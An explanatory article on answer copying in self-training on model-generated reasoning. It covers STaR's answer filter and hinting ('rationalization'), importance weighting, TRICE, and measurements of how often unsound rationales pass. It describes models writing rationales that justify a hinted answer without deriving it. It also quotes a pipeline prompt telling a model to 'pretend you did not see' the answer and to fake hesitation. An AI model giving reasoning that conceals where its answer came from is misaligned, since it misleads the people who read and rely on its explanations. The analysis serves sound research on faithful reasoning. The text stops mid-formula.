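# Answer copying in self-training on model-generated reasoning

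## How a model is trained on its own filtered reasoning

Language models answer many questions more accurately when they write out intermediate steps before the answer, so developers train models on such steps. Often the model being trained writes the steps itself. It attempts a large set of questions, a program keeps the attempts that end in the known correct answer, and the model trains on those. However, a correct final answer does not show that the reasoning produced it. A model that has the answer in its prompt, or can guess it, may write text that leads up to the answer without deriving it. This is answer copying, in which the final answer comes from a hint, a reference solution or an early unsupported statement rather than from the steps around it.

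The text a model writes before its final answer is called a rationale or a chain of thought. The best-known way of training a model on its own rationales is the Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced in *STaR* (2022). Large datasets of questions and answers already existed, but rationales were scarce because they had to come from human writers, at great expense, or from templates that work only where a general solution is already known. A model can write rationales without any training if its prompt includes a few worked examples ("few-shot prompting"), but models prompted this way usually scored well below those fine-tuned on answers alone. STaR uses a handful of worked examples to generate thousands of rationales without anyone having to check them.

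### One question through the loop

STaR needs a pretrained model, a dataset of questions with answers, and about ten worked examples that include rationales. One of its test datasets was CommonsenseQA, which has 9,741 multiple-choice training questions with five options each. One question is where you put your grapes just before checking out. The options are (a) mouth, (b) grocery cart, (c) super market, (d) fruit basket and (e) fruit market, and the correct answer is (b). In the experiments, this question was one of the ten worked examples, with a rationale from Jason Wei and colleagues' 2022 work on chain-of-thought prompting. Suppose instead that it is an ordinary training question that the model gets wrong.

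1. The program places the ten worked examples in front of the grapes question. Each consists of a question, a short rationale and an answer, so the model tends to continue in the same format.
2. The model writes a rationale and picks an option. Say it writes that fruit markets sell grapes, and picks (e).
3. The answer filter compares (e) with the recorded answer (b) and discards the whole attempt. Had the model picked (b), the filter would have kept the attempt, whatever the rationale said.
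4. The program fine-tunes the model on all the attempts it kept. Each round starts again from the original pretrained model, because further training of one and the same model risks overfitting.
5. The newly trained model attempts the questions again, and the loop repeats until accuracy stops rising.

Zelikman and colleagues state openly that the filter in step 3 assumes rationales that lead to correct answers are of better quality than those that lead to wrong ones. This is plausible on average, but it doesn't guarantee the quality of any single rationale in the training set.

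### The filter as a 0/1 reward

The loop looks like ordinary fine-tuning with a quality check, but it is also a crude form of reinforcement learning. Write $x$ for a question, $y$ for its correct answer and $r$ for a rationale. The model $M$ first samples a rationale and then an answer, so its probability of giving the answer $y$ is a sum over all the rationales it might have written:

$$p_M(y \mid x)=\sum_r p_M(r \mid x)\,p_M(y \mid x,r)$$

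An attempt at question $i$ consists of a rationale $r$ and an answer $a$. Give it a reward $R_i(a)$ of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The total expected reward is the expected number of correct answers over the dataset:

$$J=\sum_i\sum_{r,a} p_M(r,a \mid x_i)\,R_i(a)$$

To improve the model, training should move its parameters in the direction that raises $J$. The inner sum runs over all possible attempts and multiplies the probability of each by its reward. The reward does not depend on the parameters, only the probability does, and the gradient of a probability $p$ equals $p\,\nabla\log p$. Hence:

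$$\nabla J=\sum_i\sum_{r,a} p_M(r,a \mid x_i)\,R_i(a)\,\nabla\log p_M(r,a \mid x_i)$$

Sampling attempts from the model accounts for the probability at the front of the gradient, since likely attempts turn up more often. The factor $\nabla\log p_M$ is the direction that makes an attempt more probable, as a fine-tuning step on that attempt would. The reward $R_i(a)$ before it is 1 or 0. Multiplying by 0 has the same effect as deleting the attempt from the training set, so filtering attempts by their answers applies the reward in this gradient.

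For the grapes question, the attempt that ended in "fruit market" contributes nothing, so training does not make it more likely or directly make it less likely. An attempt that ends in "grocery cart" gets full weight for every word of its rationale, because the formula has no term for whether the rationale supports the answer.

STaR only approximates this objective. It generates one attempt per question by greedy decoding (choosing the most probable next token each time), whereas the formula averages over many random attempts. It also takes several gradient steps on the same batch of attempts.

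### Why the loop stalls, and what the hint does

A question the model fails contributes nothing to the gradient. The model therefore trains only on questions it can already answer, and progress stops once a round adds no newly solved questions. Greedy decoding makes this worse because it can exclude a question every time, even if the model would answer it correctly in one of ten random attempts.

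In the STaR paper's arithmetic experiments, the model learned to add two numbers by writing out a digit-by-digit scratchpad. Without further help, it generally did badly on $n$-digit sums until it did well on sums one digit shorter.

Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling more attempts per question at higher temperatures (0.5 and 0.7, which make the output more random), but this consistently produced worse models than the plain loop. Too many of the extra correct answers came with incorrect reasoning, and in arithmetic the scratchpads became nonsensical. Drawing ten samples also takes about ten times as long as drawing one.

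Newer models produce far better samples, but training still stalls on problems they never solve. In *LatentRevise* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fails all 32 attempts on 46.6% of the training problems, and Qwen3-8B-Base does so on 25.8%. Full reinforcement learning has the same limitation. GRPO, a widely used method, scores each attempt relative to the other attempts at the same problem, and *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) points out that when every attempt earns zero, there are no differences to learn from.

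For each question that the model failed, STaR uses rationalization, which adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and asks for a rationale in the same style as before. For the grapes question, the option list includes "(b) grocery cart (CORRECT)". The worked examples in the prompt are marked the same way, so the model has a pattern for arguing towards a marked option. In the paper's example, the model writes that the answer should be the place where grocery items go before checkout, that "grocery cart makes the most sense for holding grocery items", and that the answer is therefore (b). The answer filter then runs again and keeps the rationale because its final answer matches the correct one.

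Before adding the rationale to the training set, the program deletes the hint from the question. The model then trains on the plain grapes question, the rationale, and the answer (b), as though it had found the rationale without the hint. The round's training set combines these answer-conditioned examples, whose rationales were written after the model was shown the answer and asked to reach it, with the answer-blind ones from the ordinary loop.

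In the notation above, the ordinary loop draws rationales from $p_M(r \mid x)$, while rationalization draws them from something like $p_M(r \mid x,y)$. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that the second distribution may be a better place to search for rationales, and that one could view the procedure as an off-policy estimate of $J$, that is, an estimate from samples that a different distribution produced. A textbook off-policy estimate would weight each sample by the ratio

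$$\frac{p_M(r,a \mid x)}{p_M(r,a \mid x,\text{hint})}$$

so that a text which the model would almost never write without the hint counts for almost nothing. The STaR algorithm has no such weight. A hinted rationale enters the training set on the same terms as an unhinted one, however unlikely it would have been without the hint. Leaving out the weight is arguably the point of the method, since the aim is to teach the model things that it would not have written on its own. It also removes the one factor in the mathematics that would have discounted a text built around the hint.

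The model learned arithmetic much faster when the program put the correct sum in the prompt and had the model write the scratchpad and then reproduce the sum. Accuracy on two-digit addition rose from under 1% to 32% after one round, and the model could learn to add numbers of several lengths at once. After 16 rounds, overall accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 examples without rationales.

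### STaR's results with GPT-J

The base model was GPT-J, which is openly available and has 6 billion parameters. Besides CommonsenseQA, the tests included GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take two to eight calculation steps. All figures are percentages, and "data used" is the share of the training questions in the final training set.

| GPT-J variant | CommonsenseQA accuracy | Data used | GSM8K accuracy | Data used |
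| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few-shot prompt with rationales, no training | 36.6 | about 0 | 3.1 | about 0 |
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 60.0 | 100 | 5.8 | 100 |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8 | 69.7 | 10.1 | 25.0 |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5 | 86.7 | 10.7 | 28.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, the full method scored within a percentage point of a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is about thirty times larger and scored 73.0%. Most of the gain over answer-only fine-tuning came from the loop without hints. Adding hints raised accuracy by another 3.7 points, or about 45 of the 1,221 development-set questions.

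Hinted rationales covered 8.5% of the CommonsenseQA training questions and made up roughly a tenth of the examples the final model trained on. In the run with hints, the model solved 78.2% of the training questions unaided, compared with 69.7% in the run without hints, so training on the hinted rationales seems to have helped it solve other questions too. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses, since guessing at random among five options succeeds a fifth of the time. The paper's appendix also includes rationales that reach the correct option through arguments that do not support it.

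GSM8K offers almost no evidence for or against rationalization. Hints supplied 0.5% of the training problems, fewer than 40 of 7,473. Accuracy was 10.1% without hints and 10.7% with them, a difference of about eight test problems, and the run with hints had ten additional rounds of training. Zelikman and colleagues report no substantial improvement from rationalization on this dataset.

STaR's absolute scores, obtained with GPT-J, are now out of date. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.4% on GSM8K for Qwen3-8B, which is only slightly larger than GPT-J, after the model trained on its own answer-blind rationales. But a survey of self-improvement methods, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), still describes STaR's cycle of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning as the backbone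 of self-training on reasoning.

### Pipelines that still show the answer

Researchers still use the hint with the loop, but not always. Some recent papers use the name STaR for the loop without the hint, so a "STaR baseline" in a results table may never have had an answer in its prompts.

The closest successor to STaR is *ReMedi* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to predict medical outcomes, such as hospital readmission, from patient records. When the model predicts incorrectly, it receives the true outcome as a hint and writes several new rationales. The program drops those that mention the hint and keeps a correct one. Readmission is a yes-or-no question, a type that the STaR paper singled out as a poor fit because many bad rationales pass the filter through guessing.

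*Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to security alerts. The first rationales generated with hints often contained explicit statements that the answer was provided, and the developers had to add a second model as a judge to remove those rationales.

*SkillFactory* (Sprague, Lu and colleagues, 2025) prepares models for reinforcement learning by fine-tuning them on rearranged samples of their own work. Some of the mathematics questions are too hard for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so their prompts include the answer. One such prompt contains a question about the perimeter of a triangle inside an ellipse, the answer 20, and the instruction "Pretend you did not see this and instead reason to this answer." A filter then removes every response that contains the word "hint".

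Researchers also give the correct answer to large models that write rationales for smaller ones. In *HEAL* (2026), Zhang, Yan and colleagues use Qwen3-32B as the teacher. It found no correct solution to about 13% of the hard problems from AIME 2025, an American competition for strong high-school students, in 64 attempts at each. They keep such problems and give the teacher the correct answer, either from the start or at the point where its reasoning becomes most uncertain.

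Other pipelines show the model more than the final answer. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes five levels of hint for problems that the model keeps failing. The last level is a complete solution, and the model gets the lowest level that works. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) also raises the hint level step by step, and at the top level has the model paraphrase the reference solution. Unlike STaR, it applies an importance-sampling weight of the kind discussed above as a correction.

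A more cautious design withholds the end of the solution. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) shows the model the first 80% of a human-written solution, which usually leaves out the answer. Of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, this method alone solved 5.85%, and ordinary sampling alone solved 3.61%. The paper also reports that the model almost always worked out its own reasoning even when it saw the full solution, so a visible answer does not always lead to copying.

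The share of training rationales that the model wrote after seeing the answer depends on how often it fails without it. The share was one in ten in STaR, but 45.8% when Lee and colleagues rebuilt the recipe with Qwen3-8B. Their resulting model scored 4.0 points lower on a standard mathematics test than one trained only on the rationales written without seeing the answer.

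## Why the answer check lets copied answers through

Because the answer filter checks only the final answer, a rationale with mistakes in it can still pass.

*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) includes a GSM8K example in which a wrong rationale reaches the right answer. Samantha's last name is three letters shorter than Bobbie's, and Bobbie's would be twice as long as Jamie Grey's if it lost two letters. "Grey" has four letters, so Bobbie's name has 2 × 4 + 2 = 10 and Samantha's has 7. The model counted five letters in Jamie's last name, doubled them to ten, and didn't add back Bobbie's two. The two mistakes cancelled, so the final answer was still 7 and the rationale passed the answer check. Mistakes rarely cancel like this, whereas an answer copied from a hint is always right.

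### How many unsound rationales pass

Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions with five options each. It solves 40 of them by sound reasoning. On the other 60, it writes something that doesn't settle the question and then picks an option at random, which is right 12 times. The filter keeps 52 rationales, and 12 of those, or 23%, are unsound. That is still a large improvement on the 60% that were unsound before filtering.

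STaR then gives the model hints for the 48 questions it got wrong. In the worst case, the model always repeats the hinted answer and none of the hinted rationales is sound. All 100 questions then have a rationale that passes the filter, but 60 of these rationales are unsound, the same share as without the filter.

Even without hints, the answer check lets many unsound rationales through on yes/no questions. Random guessing gets 30 of the 60 unsolved questions right. Together with the 40 sound rationales, that makes 70 that pass, of which 43% are unsound.

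Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, give the general formula. Let $\alpha$ be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, and $\varepsilon$ the chance that an unsound attempt passes anyway. If every sound attempt passes, the unsound share of what the filter keeps is

$$\Psi=\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}$$

The table applies the formula with $\alpha$ = 40%. All figures are percentages, and the 1% for free-form numbers is only an illustration.

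| Kind of question | Chance that an unsound rationale passes | Rationales kept | Unsound share of those kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free-form number | 1 | 40.6 | 1.5 |
| Five options, random guess | 20 | 52 | 23 |
| Five options, simple heuristics | 30 | 58 | 31 |
| Yes/no, random guess | 50 | 70 | 43 |
| Any kind, with hints for failures | 100 | 100 | 60 |

The 30% comes from CommonsenseQA. Zelikman and colleagues note that heuristics on this dataset, such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question, beat random guessing without any reasoning. Numeric answers, like those in GSM8K, are much harder to guess, and Phan and colleagues found right answers with wrong reasons far less often on GSM8K than on multiple-choice tasks. With a hint, the model can copy a number as easily as a letter, so numeric answers no longer offer this protection.

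The last row is an upper limit, because GPT-J often missed the answer even when given the hint. In the final STaR runs, only about four in ten hinted attempts passed on CommonsenseQA, and fewer than one in a hundred on GSM8K. Some hinted rationales are also sound, but in the five-option example, more than 77% of them would have to be sound to keep the unsound share from rising above 23%.

Random guessing is also a simplification. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) examined repeated attempts by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and found problems on which the model often fails and gives nearly the same wrong answer each time. On these problems, $\varepsilon$ is close to 0 and the filter works well. When a shortcut reliably leads to the right option, $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 and the filter can't remove the shortcut.

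The filter also discards good reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compares training on 1,000 unfiltered reasoning traces with training on only the 421 that reached the correct answer, and concludes that the failed traces still teach useful habits, such as breaking a problem down and checking intermediate results. Filtering had mostly removed long, exploratory attempts at hard problems. The unfiltered set was more than twice as large, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the filter.

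### More attempts bring more lucky answers

Drawing more samples instead of giving hints keeps the answer hidden from the model, but it also gives the model more chances to guess. Suppose the program makes ten attempts at each five-option question and keeps one rationale that reaches the right answer. A model that guesses independently each time picks the right option at least once with probability $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89%. About 54 of the 60 unsolved questions then contribute an unsound rationale, and the unsound share of the kept rationales rises from 23% to 57%, nearly as high as with hints.

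Lucky guesses may partly explain why sampling at higher temperatures made STaR's models worse. They can hardly explain the nonsensical arithmetic scratchpads, though, because a random guess at a long sum almost never succeeds. Presumably the model could produce some sums without the scratchpad, as the model trained without rationales did. So $\varepsilon$ has to include every way of reaching the answer without using the written steps.

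Phan and colleagues had less trouble with this. They sampled at temperature 1 and got some correct answers for the wrong reasons, but this did not seem to stop the model from improving on most tasks. They suggest that their base models, from Google's PaLM 2 family, were stronger than GPT-J and wrote good rationales more often from the start, which corresponds to a higher $\alpha$ in the formula.

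Rao and colleagues measured how the problem grows with the number of attempts. They grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts it took to get both a solution that passed the automatic check and one that failed, then had human experts re-mark some of the solutions that passed. The experts rejected 28% of these solutions for problems that took two attempts, 35% for those that took three or four, and 49% for those that took five to eight. Two language models used as judges rejected far fewer, between 12% and 24% for one and between 7% and 13% for the other, so the true rate is uncertain. For all three evaluators, the rejection rate rose with the number of attempts.

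### Training only on certified reasoning

If unsound rationales hold the loop back, removing them should help even when the number of correct answers stays the same or falls. In *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models*, Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) tested this without any hints on PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false questions about lists of rules, some of which concern made-up concepts ("Every wumpus is feisty"). The rules do not have to match common sense, so a model often can't rely on what it already knows, but it can still get half the answers right by guessing.

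Their tool, LogicGuide, connects the language model to a theorem prover. The model first restates the assumptions in a formal language. Whenever it starts a formal inference, the prover lists the conclusions that validly follow, and the model must choose one of them. Outside these steps it writes freely, so it can still make a few valid inferences and then give up and guess. An answer counts as certified only if the formal steps establish it.

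The experiment trained LLaMA 13B, an open model from Meta, with two rounds of STaR on 200 problems that needed one to five steps, then tested it on new problems.

- Training on all unguided rationales with correct answers brought no meaningful improvement.
- Training on all guided rationales with correct answers raised accuracy from 72% to 80% after one round.
- Training only on certified rationales raised accuracy to as much as 86%.

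The two guided runs are the most useful comparison because they used the same tool to help write the rationales and differed only in the filter. Removing the guesses raised the score by about six points. The experiment used one small model on a narrow task, so the exact size of the gain means little. Certification covers the inferences but not the translation into formal language, and the guided models formally derived a wrong answer in 1.6% of solutions.

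Poesia and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 correct solutions to such logic puzzles. They tested it without LogicGuide on ReClor, a set of four-option questions from exams such as the LSAT. The original model scored 52.5%. It reached 58.3% after training on ordinary correct solutions and 65% after training on solutions written with LogicGuide. Training on solutions checked only for the right answer did help here, but less than half as much as training on the LogicGuide solutions.

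### Hinted rationales come from the wrong distribution

Few subjects have a theorem prover to certify the steps. Probability theory offers another standard, which depends only on the model's own behaviour. With $x$ for the question, $y$ for its correct answer and $r$ for a rationale, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(r\mid x,y)=\frac{p(r\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,r)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

This is called the posterior over rationales. A rationale has a high posterior probability if the model would readily write it unaided and then give the correct answer. The denominator is the model's overall chance of answering the question correctly, which is the same for every rationale.

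The posterior matters because it appears in the gradient. To make the correct answer more probable, training should raise $\log p(y\mid x)$. If the end of the rationale fixes the answer, as Phan and colleagues assume, then

$$\nabla\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_r p(r\mid x,y)\,\nabla\log p(r\mid x)$$

In words, training should make each rationale more likely in proportion to its posterior probability.

For each question, the ordinary loop with random sampling correctly samples from the posterior, because it draws a rationale from $p(r\mid x)$ and keeps it with probability $p(y\mid x,r)$. But the posterior also includes lucky guesses. In the five-option example, sound rationales have a weight of 0.4 × 1 and unsound ones 0.6 × 0.2, so unsound rationales again make up 23% of the total weight.

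*Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness* (2026) states when the posterior is at least as good a source as the model's unaided output. Let $S(r)$ be any score for the quality of a rationale. The condition is that, across the rationales the model writes unaided, $S(r)$ and $p(y\mid x,r)$ do not have a negative covariance. The reason is a short identity:

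$$\mathbb{E}_{p(r\mid x,y)}[S]-\mathbb{E}_{p(r\mid x)}[S]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(S(r),\,p(y\mid x,r)\big)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

This is a precise version of STaR's assumption that rationales with correct answers are better on average. If bad rationales lead to the right answer as often as good ones, the covariance between rationale quality and answer correctness is zero, and filtering doesn't improve the average rationale.

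None of this carries over directly to hints. A model with the answer in its prompt writes from some other distribution, $q(r\mid x,y)$, which depends on how it responds to the hint. Nothing makes $q$ equal to the posterior. To train on samples from $q$ as though they came from the posterior, multiply and divide by $q$ inside the gradient:

$$\sum_r p(r\mid x,y)\,\nabla\log p(r\mid x)=\sum_r q(r\mid x,y)\,\frac{p(r\mid x,y)}{q(r\mid x,y)}\,\nabla\log p(r\mid x)$$

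The fraction on the right is the importance weight. Substituting Bayes' rule and dropping $p(y\mid x)$, which is constant for each question, gives

$$w(r)=\frac{p(r\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,r)}{q(r\mid x,y)}$$

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits this weight into a likelihood ratio, $p(r\mid x)/q(r\mid x,y)$, and the answer probability, $p(y\mid x,r)$.

Suppose the hint for the grapes question is "grocery cart" and the model would have answered "fruit market" without it. One hinted rationale begins "The answer is grocery cart" and then adds a reason. Suppose also that the model assigns "grocery cart" a probability of 0.9 at that point with the hint and 0.02 without it, and that the probabilities of all other words are the same in both cases. The likelihood ratio is 0.02/0.9, or about 0.022. The answer probability is close to 1 because the rationale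 already contains the answer, so the weight is also about 0.022.

Another hinted rationale is that just before checkout, a shopper is still in the store and carrying the groceries in something. If the unaided model is half as likely as the hinted one to write this, and would then choose the cart 80% of the time, the weight is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, about eighteen times the other rationale's weight. STaR gives both rationales a weight of 1.

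However, the weight does not measure whether a rationale is sound. A rationale that simply states "grocery cart" gets a weight near 1 if the unaided model would have guessed that answer, while a good argument that the model would almost never produce by itself gets a tiny weight.

### Why the weights are hard to use

Phan and colleagues trained a hinted writer, which they call the guide, together with the model and applied these weights to the guide's samples. At first the rationales shrank until some were empty. A likelihood ratio is a product of one factor per token, and most of these factors are slightly below 1, so long texts tend to get lower weights than short ones.

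With careful tuning, the rationales sometimes stayed at a normal length, but then the guide learned to copy the answer. In one problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. Both the guide and the unhinted model wrongly calculated a loss of $10,000, but the guide then gave the correct final answer, 70,000.

Up to the final-answer section, the guide's text differed from the unaided model's by 0.61 nats on average, a probability ratio of less than 2. In the final-answer section, the difference was 42.5 nats, a ratio of around $10^{18}$. Phan and colleagues concluded that the guide was only copying the answer and "was not 'reasoning backwards'".

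Such a ratio can still leave copied rationales in training because the method rescales the weights to add up to 1 within each group of samples. If every sample for a question copies the answer, the copies still share the full weight.

In long rationales, the product of thousands of per-token ratios varies greatly from sample to sample, so Zhou and colleagues replace the likelihood ratio with its geometric mean per token. This makes training more stable but weakens the penalty for announcing an answer. In a 1,000-token rationale where only the announcement differs, the ratio of 0.022 becomes $0.022^{1/1000}$, or about 0.996. They also warn that a writer model given a hint can collapse into leaking the answer into its reasoning. To prevent this, they train their writer on the unaided model's own traces.

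### Resampling the rationales with TRICE

Phan and colleagues eventually avoided the weights. Their method, TRICE, treats the rationale as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity between the question and the answer, and keeps resampling it as the model changes.

1. The program stores one rationale for each training question. It can get this first rationale from a hinted prompt, which states the answer and then asks the model to think step by step.
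2. For each question in a batch, the current model writes a new rationale without the hint.
3. If the new rationale ends in the correct answer, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise the stored one remains.
4. The model trains on the stored rationales in the batch that end correctly, and the program moves on to the next batch.

Step 3 is a simple case of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which approaches a distribution through repeated random updates. Because the model proposes new rationales without seeing the answer, $p(r\mid x)$ cancels out of the acceptance rule, which then depends only on whether the answer is correct. The stored rationales gradually approach the posterior without the need to calculate a likelihood ratio.

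A hinted rationale therefore stays only until the model solves the question itself. If the model succeeds one time in ten, this takes about ten visits on average. If it never succeeds, the hinted rationale stays for good and receives full weight, as in STaR. A refinement called a control variate also trains the model to make its failed attempts less likely, and relies on them more as the model's accuracy rises.

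TRICE also differs from STaR in how it weights hard questions. STaR approximately maximises $p(y\mid x)$, whose gradient is $p(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x)$. A question the model answers correctly 5% of the time therefore gets a tenth of the weight of one it answers correctly half the time. TRICE maximises $\log p(y\mid x)$, which removes the factor $p(y\mid x)$ from the gradient.

The experiments kept PaLM 2-M's weights fixed and trained only a short sequence of vectors placed before the prompt. The tests were GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks, most with only 150 training examples. The figures are accuracies in percent, with one answer per question.

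| Method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on answers only | 70.4 | 19.4 |
| STaR | 62.0 | 53.5 |
| Four unhinted samples per question, correct ones kept | 64.6 | 77.9 |
| TRICE without control variate | 67.8 | 72.8 |
| TRICE with control variate | 72.8 | 74.7 |

TRICE clearly beat STaR on both tests, but on GSM8K, sampling four times and keeping the correct rationales did better than either. We can learn little about hints from this comparison, because STaR and TRICE also differ in their objective, in how they sample and in how often they renew their rationales. On GSM8K, Phan and colleagues started TRICE from rationales generated without hints, because training had converged more slowly and given worse results when the prompt included the answer. They suspect that a visible answer sometimes encourages untrustworthy explanations. They did not formally evaluate the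 quality of the reasoning in any of these runs.

They attribute STaR's poor scores to the model memorising a fixed set of rationales. STaR trains the model for many steps on the same rationales before generating new ones. By the end of the last round on BIG-Bench Hard, the average loss for a whole rationale was below 0.06 on every task and below 0.01 on 19 of the 27. A loss of 0.06 means the model assigns a probability of about 94% to reproducing the rationale word for word. When it next writes rationales by greedy decoding, it will almost certainly produce the same ones.

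A copied rationale may therefore need only one hint. Once the model has memorised the text, it can reproduce it in the next round with no hint in the prompt, and the program will then count it as answer-blind.

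## What copying looks like and how it develops over rounds

Zelikman and colleagues collected CommonsenseQA rationales that reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning. Some of the faults don't show where the answer came from. When asked where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel has run up to its home, the model made the true but irrelevant point that squirrels are not small dogs, then concluded "tree". Other rationales show more clearly that the answer did not come from the reasoning.

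### The rationale supports a different answer

In one question, Billy buys coffee while waiting for his wife to arrive from France, and the model has to say where he might be. The options include an airport and a train station, and the hint marked the train station as correct. The model wrote that an airport is a place where people can wait for flights, and then answered "train station".

Zelikman and colleagues call this hint short-cutting, where the model gives the hinted answer regardless of its rationale. They also list the question as one of the dataset's ambiguous ones, with a surprising official answer, so the model's reasoning was arguably better than the answer key. Phan and colleagues' guide model did the same thing when it calculated a loss of $10,000 and then answered 70,000.

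A model can copy the hinted answer without any fine-tuning. The STaR appendix includes ten randomly chosen rationales that GPT-J wrote from hints before it was fine-tuned. For a question about where an American town's courthouse is likely to be, the hint marked "center of town" as correct. GPT-J wrote that the capital city is the location of the capital of a state, which if anything supports another option, "capital city", but it still answered "center of town".

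### The rationale only asserts the answer

More often the text and the answer agree, but the text gives no reason. Zelikman and colleagues describe two versions of this:

- **Question implies answer.** What might someone get from learning about science? The model wrote that the answer must be something that someone would get from learning about science, that learning about science would increase knowledge, and that the answer is therefore "increased knowledge". It restated the question and claimed that the chosen option fits.
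- **Begging the question.** A singer on a large stage caught his foot on a wire and had a small what? The model wrote that the answer must be something that would cause the singer to stumble, and concluded "stumble". It had already put the answer into its restatement of the question.

Three of GPT-J's ten hinted rationales give no reason. Another four, including the courthouse one, add a sentence that doesn't lead to the answer. The remaining three at least connect the answer to the question, for instance with the fact that dogs bark to communicate.

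However, a bare assertion doesn't prove that the model copied a hint. The appendix also prints 50 rationales that GPT-J wrote without hints, and 13 of them go straight from restating the question to naming the answer. The model may have guessed or known the answer. Human annotators do this too. A collection of human explanations for the same dataset includes "The only answer that makes sense" and more than 400 copies of "Rivers flow trough valleys".

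Sometimes the copying is explicit. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* reports outputs resembling "the answer is provided, and thus the correct answer is malicious".

### A long chain of thought built around an early answer

STaR's rationales are a few sentences long, whereas current reasoning models write thousands of words. In the answer-conditioned chains that Lee and colleagues collected, the median length was about 18,200 characters, and the correct answer first appeared after a median of 4,500 characters, compared with 12,200 in answer-blind chains for the same problems. Once a model has stated the answer in an answer-conditioned chain, it can argue towards that answer at length, with calculations and apparent checks. The resulting chain may contain many true steps and no contradictions.

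An early answer can also be an honest guess that the model goes on to test, so a single chain is hard to judge.

Copying can also look like hesitation. For problems with hints, the prompt that Sprague and colleagues used tells the model not to mention the hint. It suggests wording such as "this does not feel right... maybe I should try again" instead, after which the model should reason toward the hinted answer. The resulting text may look like a change of mind even though the prompt fixed the conclusion beforehand. Removing responses that contain the word "hint" does not catch these cases. Zelikman and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model chooses an answer internally before writing a rationale to justify it, in which case the text might show no sign of copying.

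### Copied wording is a separate matter

Most of STaR's worked examples begin with "The answer must be" or "The answer should be", and so do nearly all of the model's rationales. The model is copying the examples' style, which is little evidence of where its answers came from. For example, the rationale about barking dogs follows the template but still gives a relevant reason.

The template can produce odd results. One worked example explains that the answer should be a feeling that would cause someone to get divorced. After training without hints, the model wrote that the opposite of remembering must be "a feeling which would cause someone to not remember something". It had copied the phrase from the worked example, but it could not have copied "forgetting" from a hint, because there was none.

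A rationale can also repeat most of the question for good reason, because a solution to a word problem needs the problem's numbers. So a measure of repeated wording can overstate copying when the model derived the answer properly, and miss a short rationale that takes only its last word from the hint.

### STaR's dilemma over hints

STaR deletes the hint before training, so the model never trains on a question with an option marked "(CORRECT)". Only the worked examples in its prompt show how to use the mark. Zelikman and colleagues also tried dropping these examples after the first round, which reduces the compute needed for generation. The model then became gradually worse at rationalization, presumably because neither its prompt nor its training data showed how to use the mark.

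One solution, meant to preserve the model's ability to rationalize, was to leave hints in some of the training questions. But the model seemed to learn that the final answer always matches the hint. The answer filter guarantees this match, because it discards every hinted rationale that ends in another answer. The hint therefore predicts the final answer perfectly, which the rationale does not, so training favours a model that ignores its own rationale when choosing the answer. The train-station example comes from these experiments. Zelikman and colleagues don't report how often the model took this shortcut, so it could have been rare or common.

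Keeping the worked examples avoids the dilemma, and STaR's best models did so. On CommonsenseQA, hinted rationales added 3.7 points when the fine-tuning data also included the worked examples, and 9.0 points (from 60.9% to 69.9%) when it did not. The larger gain therefore came in a setting close to the one where the model gradually loses the ability to use hints.

### What could make copying grow or shrink

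Copying can carry over from one round to the next through the model's weights or the rationales it generates. *AdaSTaR* (2025) distinguishes two designs. In a resetting loop, such as STaR, each round trains the original model again on the newest rationales. In an accumulating loop, each round continues training the last model. Resetting discards any tendency to copy stored in the weights, but the previous model generated the new rationales, so training on them can bring copying back. In an accumulating loop, copying can persist through the weights even if the new rationales are free of it.

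Zelikman and colleagues found that worked examples in the prompt greatly reduce "drift", in which later rationales look less and less like the original examples. That could keep bad patterns from developing, but it also makes the model's rationales depend on the quality of the examples.

The share of hinted questions falls as the model improves. GPT-J started at about 37% accuracy on CommonsenseQA. If four in ten hinted attempts passed the filter in the first round, as they did in the last, hinted rationales made up about 40% of the first training set. By the last round they made up about 10%.

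This is only partly reassuring. Zelikman and colleagues point out that the questions still needing hints at the end are those whose rationales the model did not learn well from, which suggests that these rationales were poor. Hinted rationales may also have a larger effect than their number suggests, at least in the first round, because the model already assigns high probability to its unaided answers and so learns less from them. Finally, a hinted rationale that the model has memorised counts as unaided when the model reproduces it without the hint.

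A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether the habit passes to unaided rationales. Let $c_n$ be the share of copied rationales in round $n$'s training set, $s$ the share of hinted rationales in the next round, and $k$ the share of those that are copied. Suppose the copied share among the next round's unaided rationales is $t\,c_n$, where $t$ measures how strongly the habit passes on. Then

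$$c_{n+1}=s\,k+(1-s)\,t\,c_n$$

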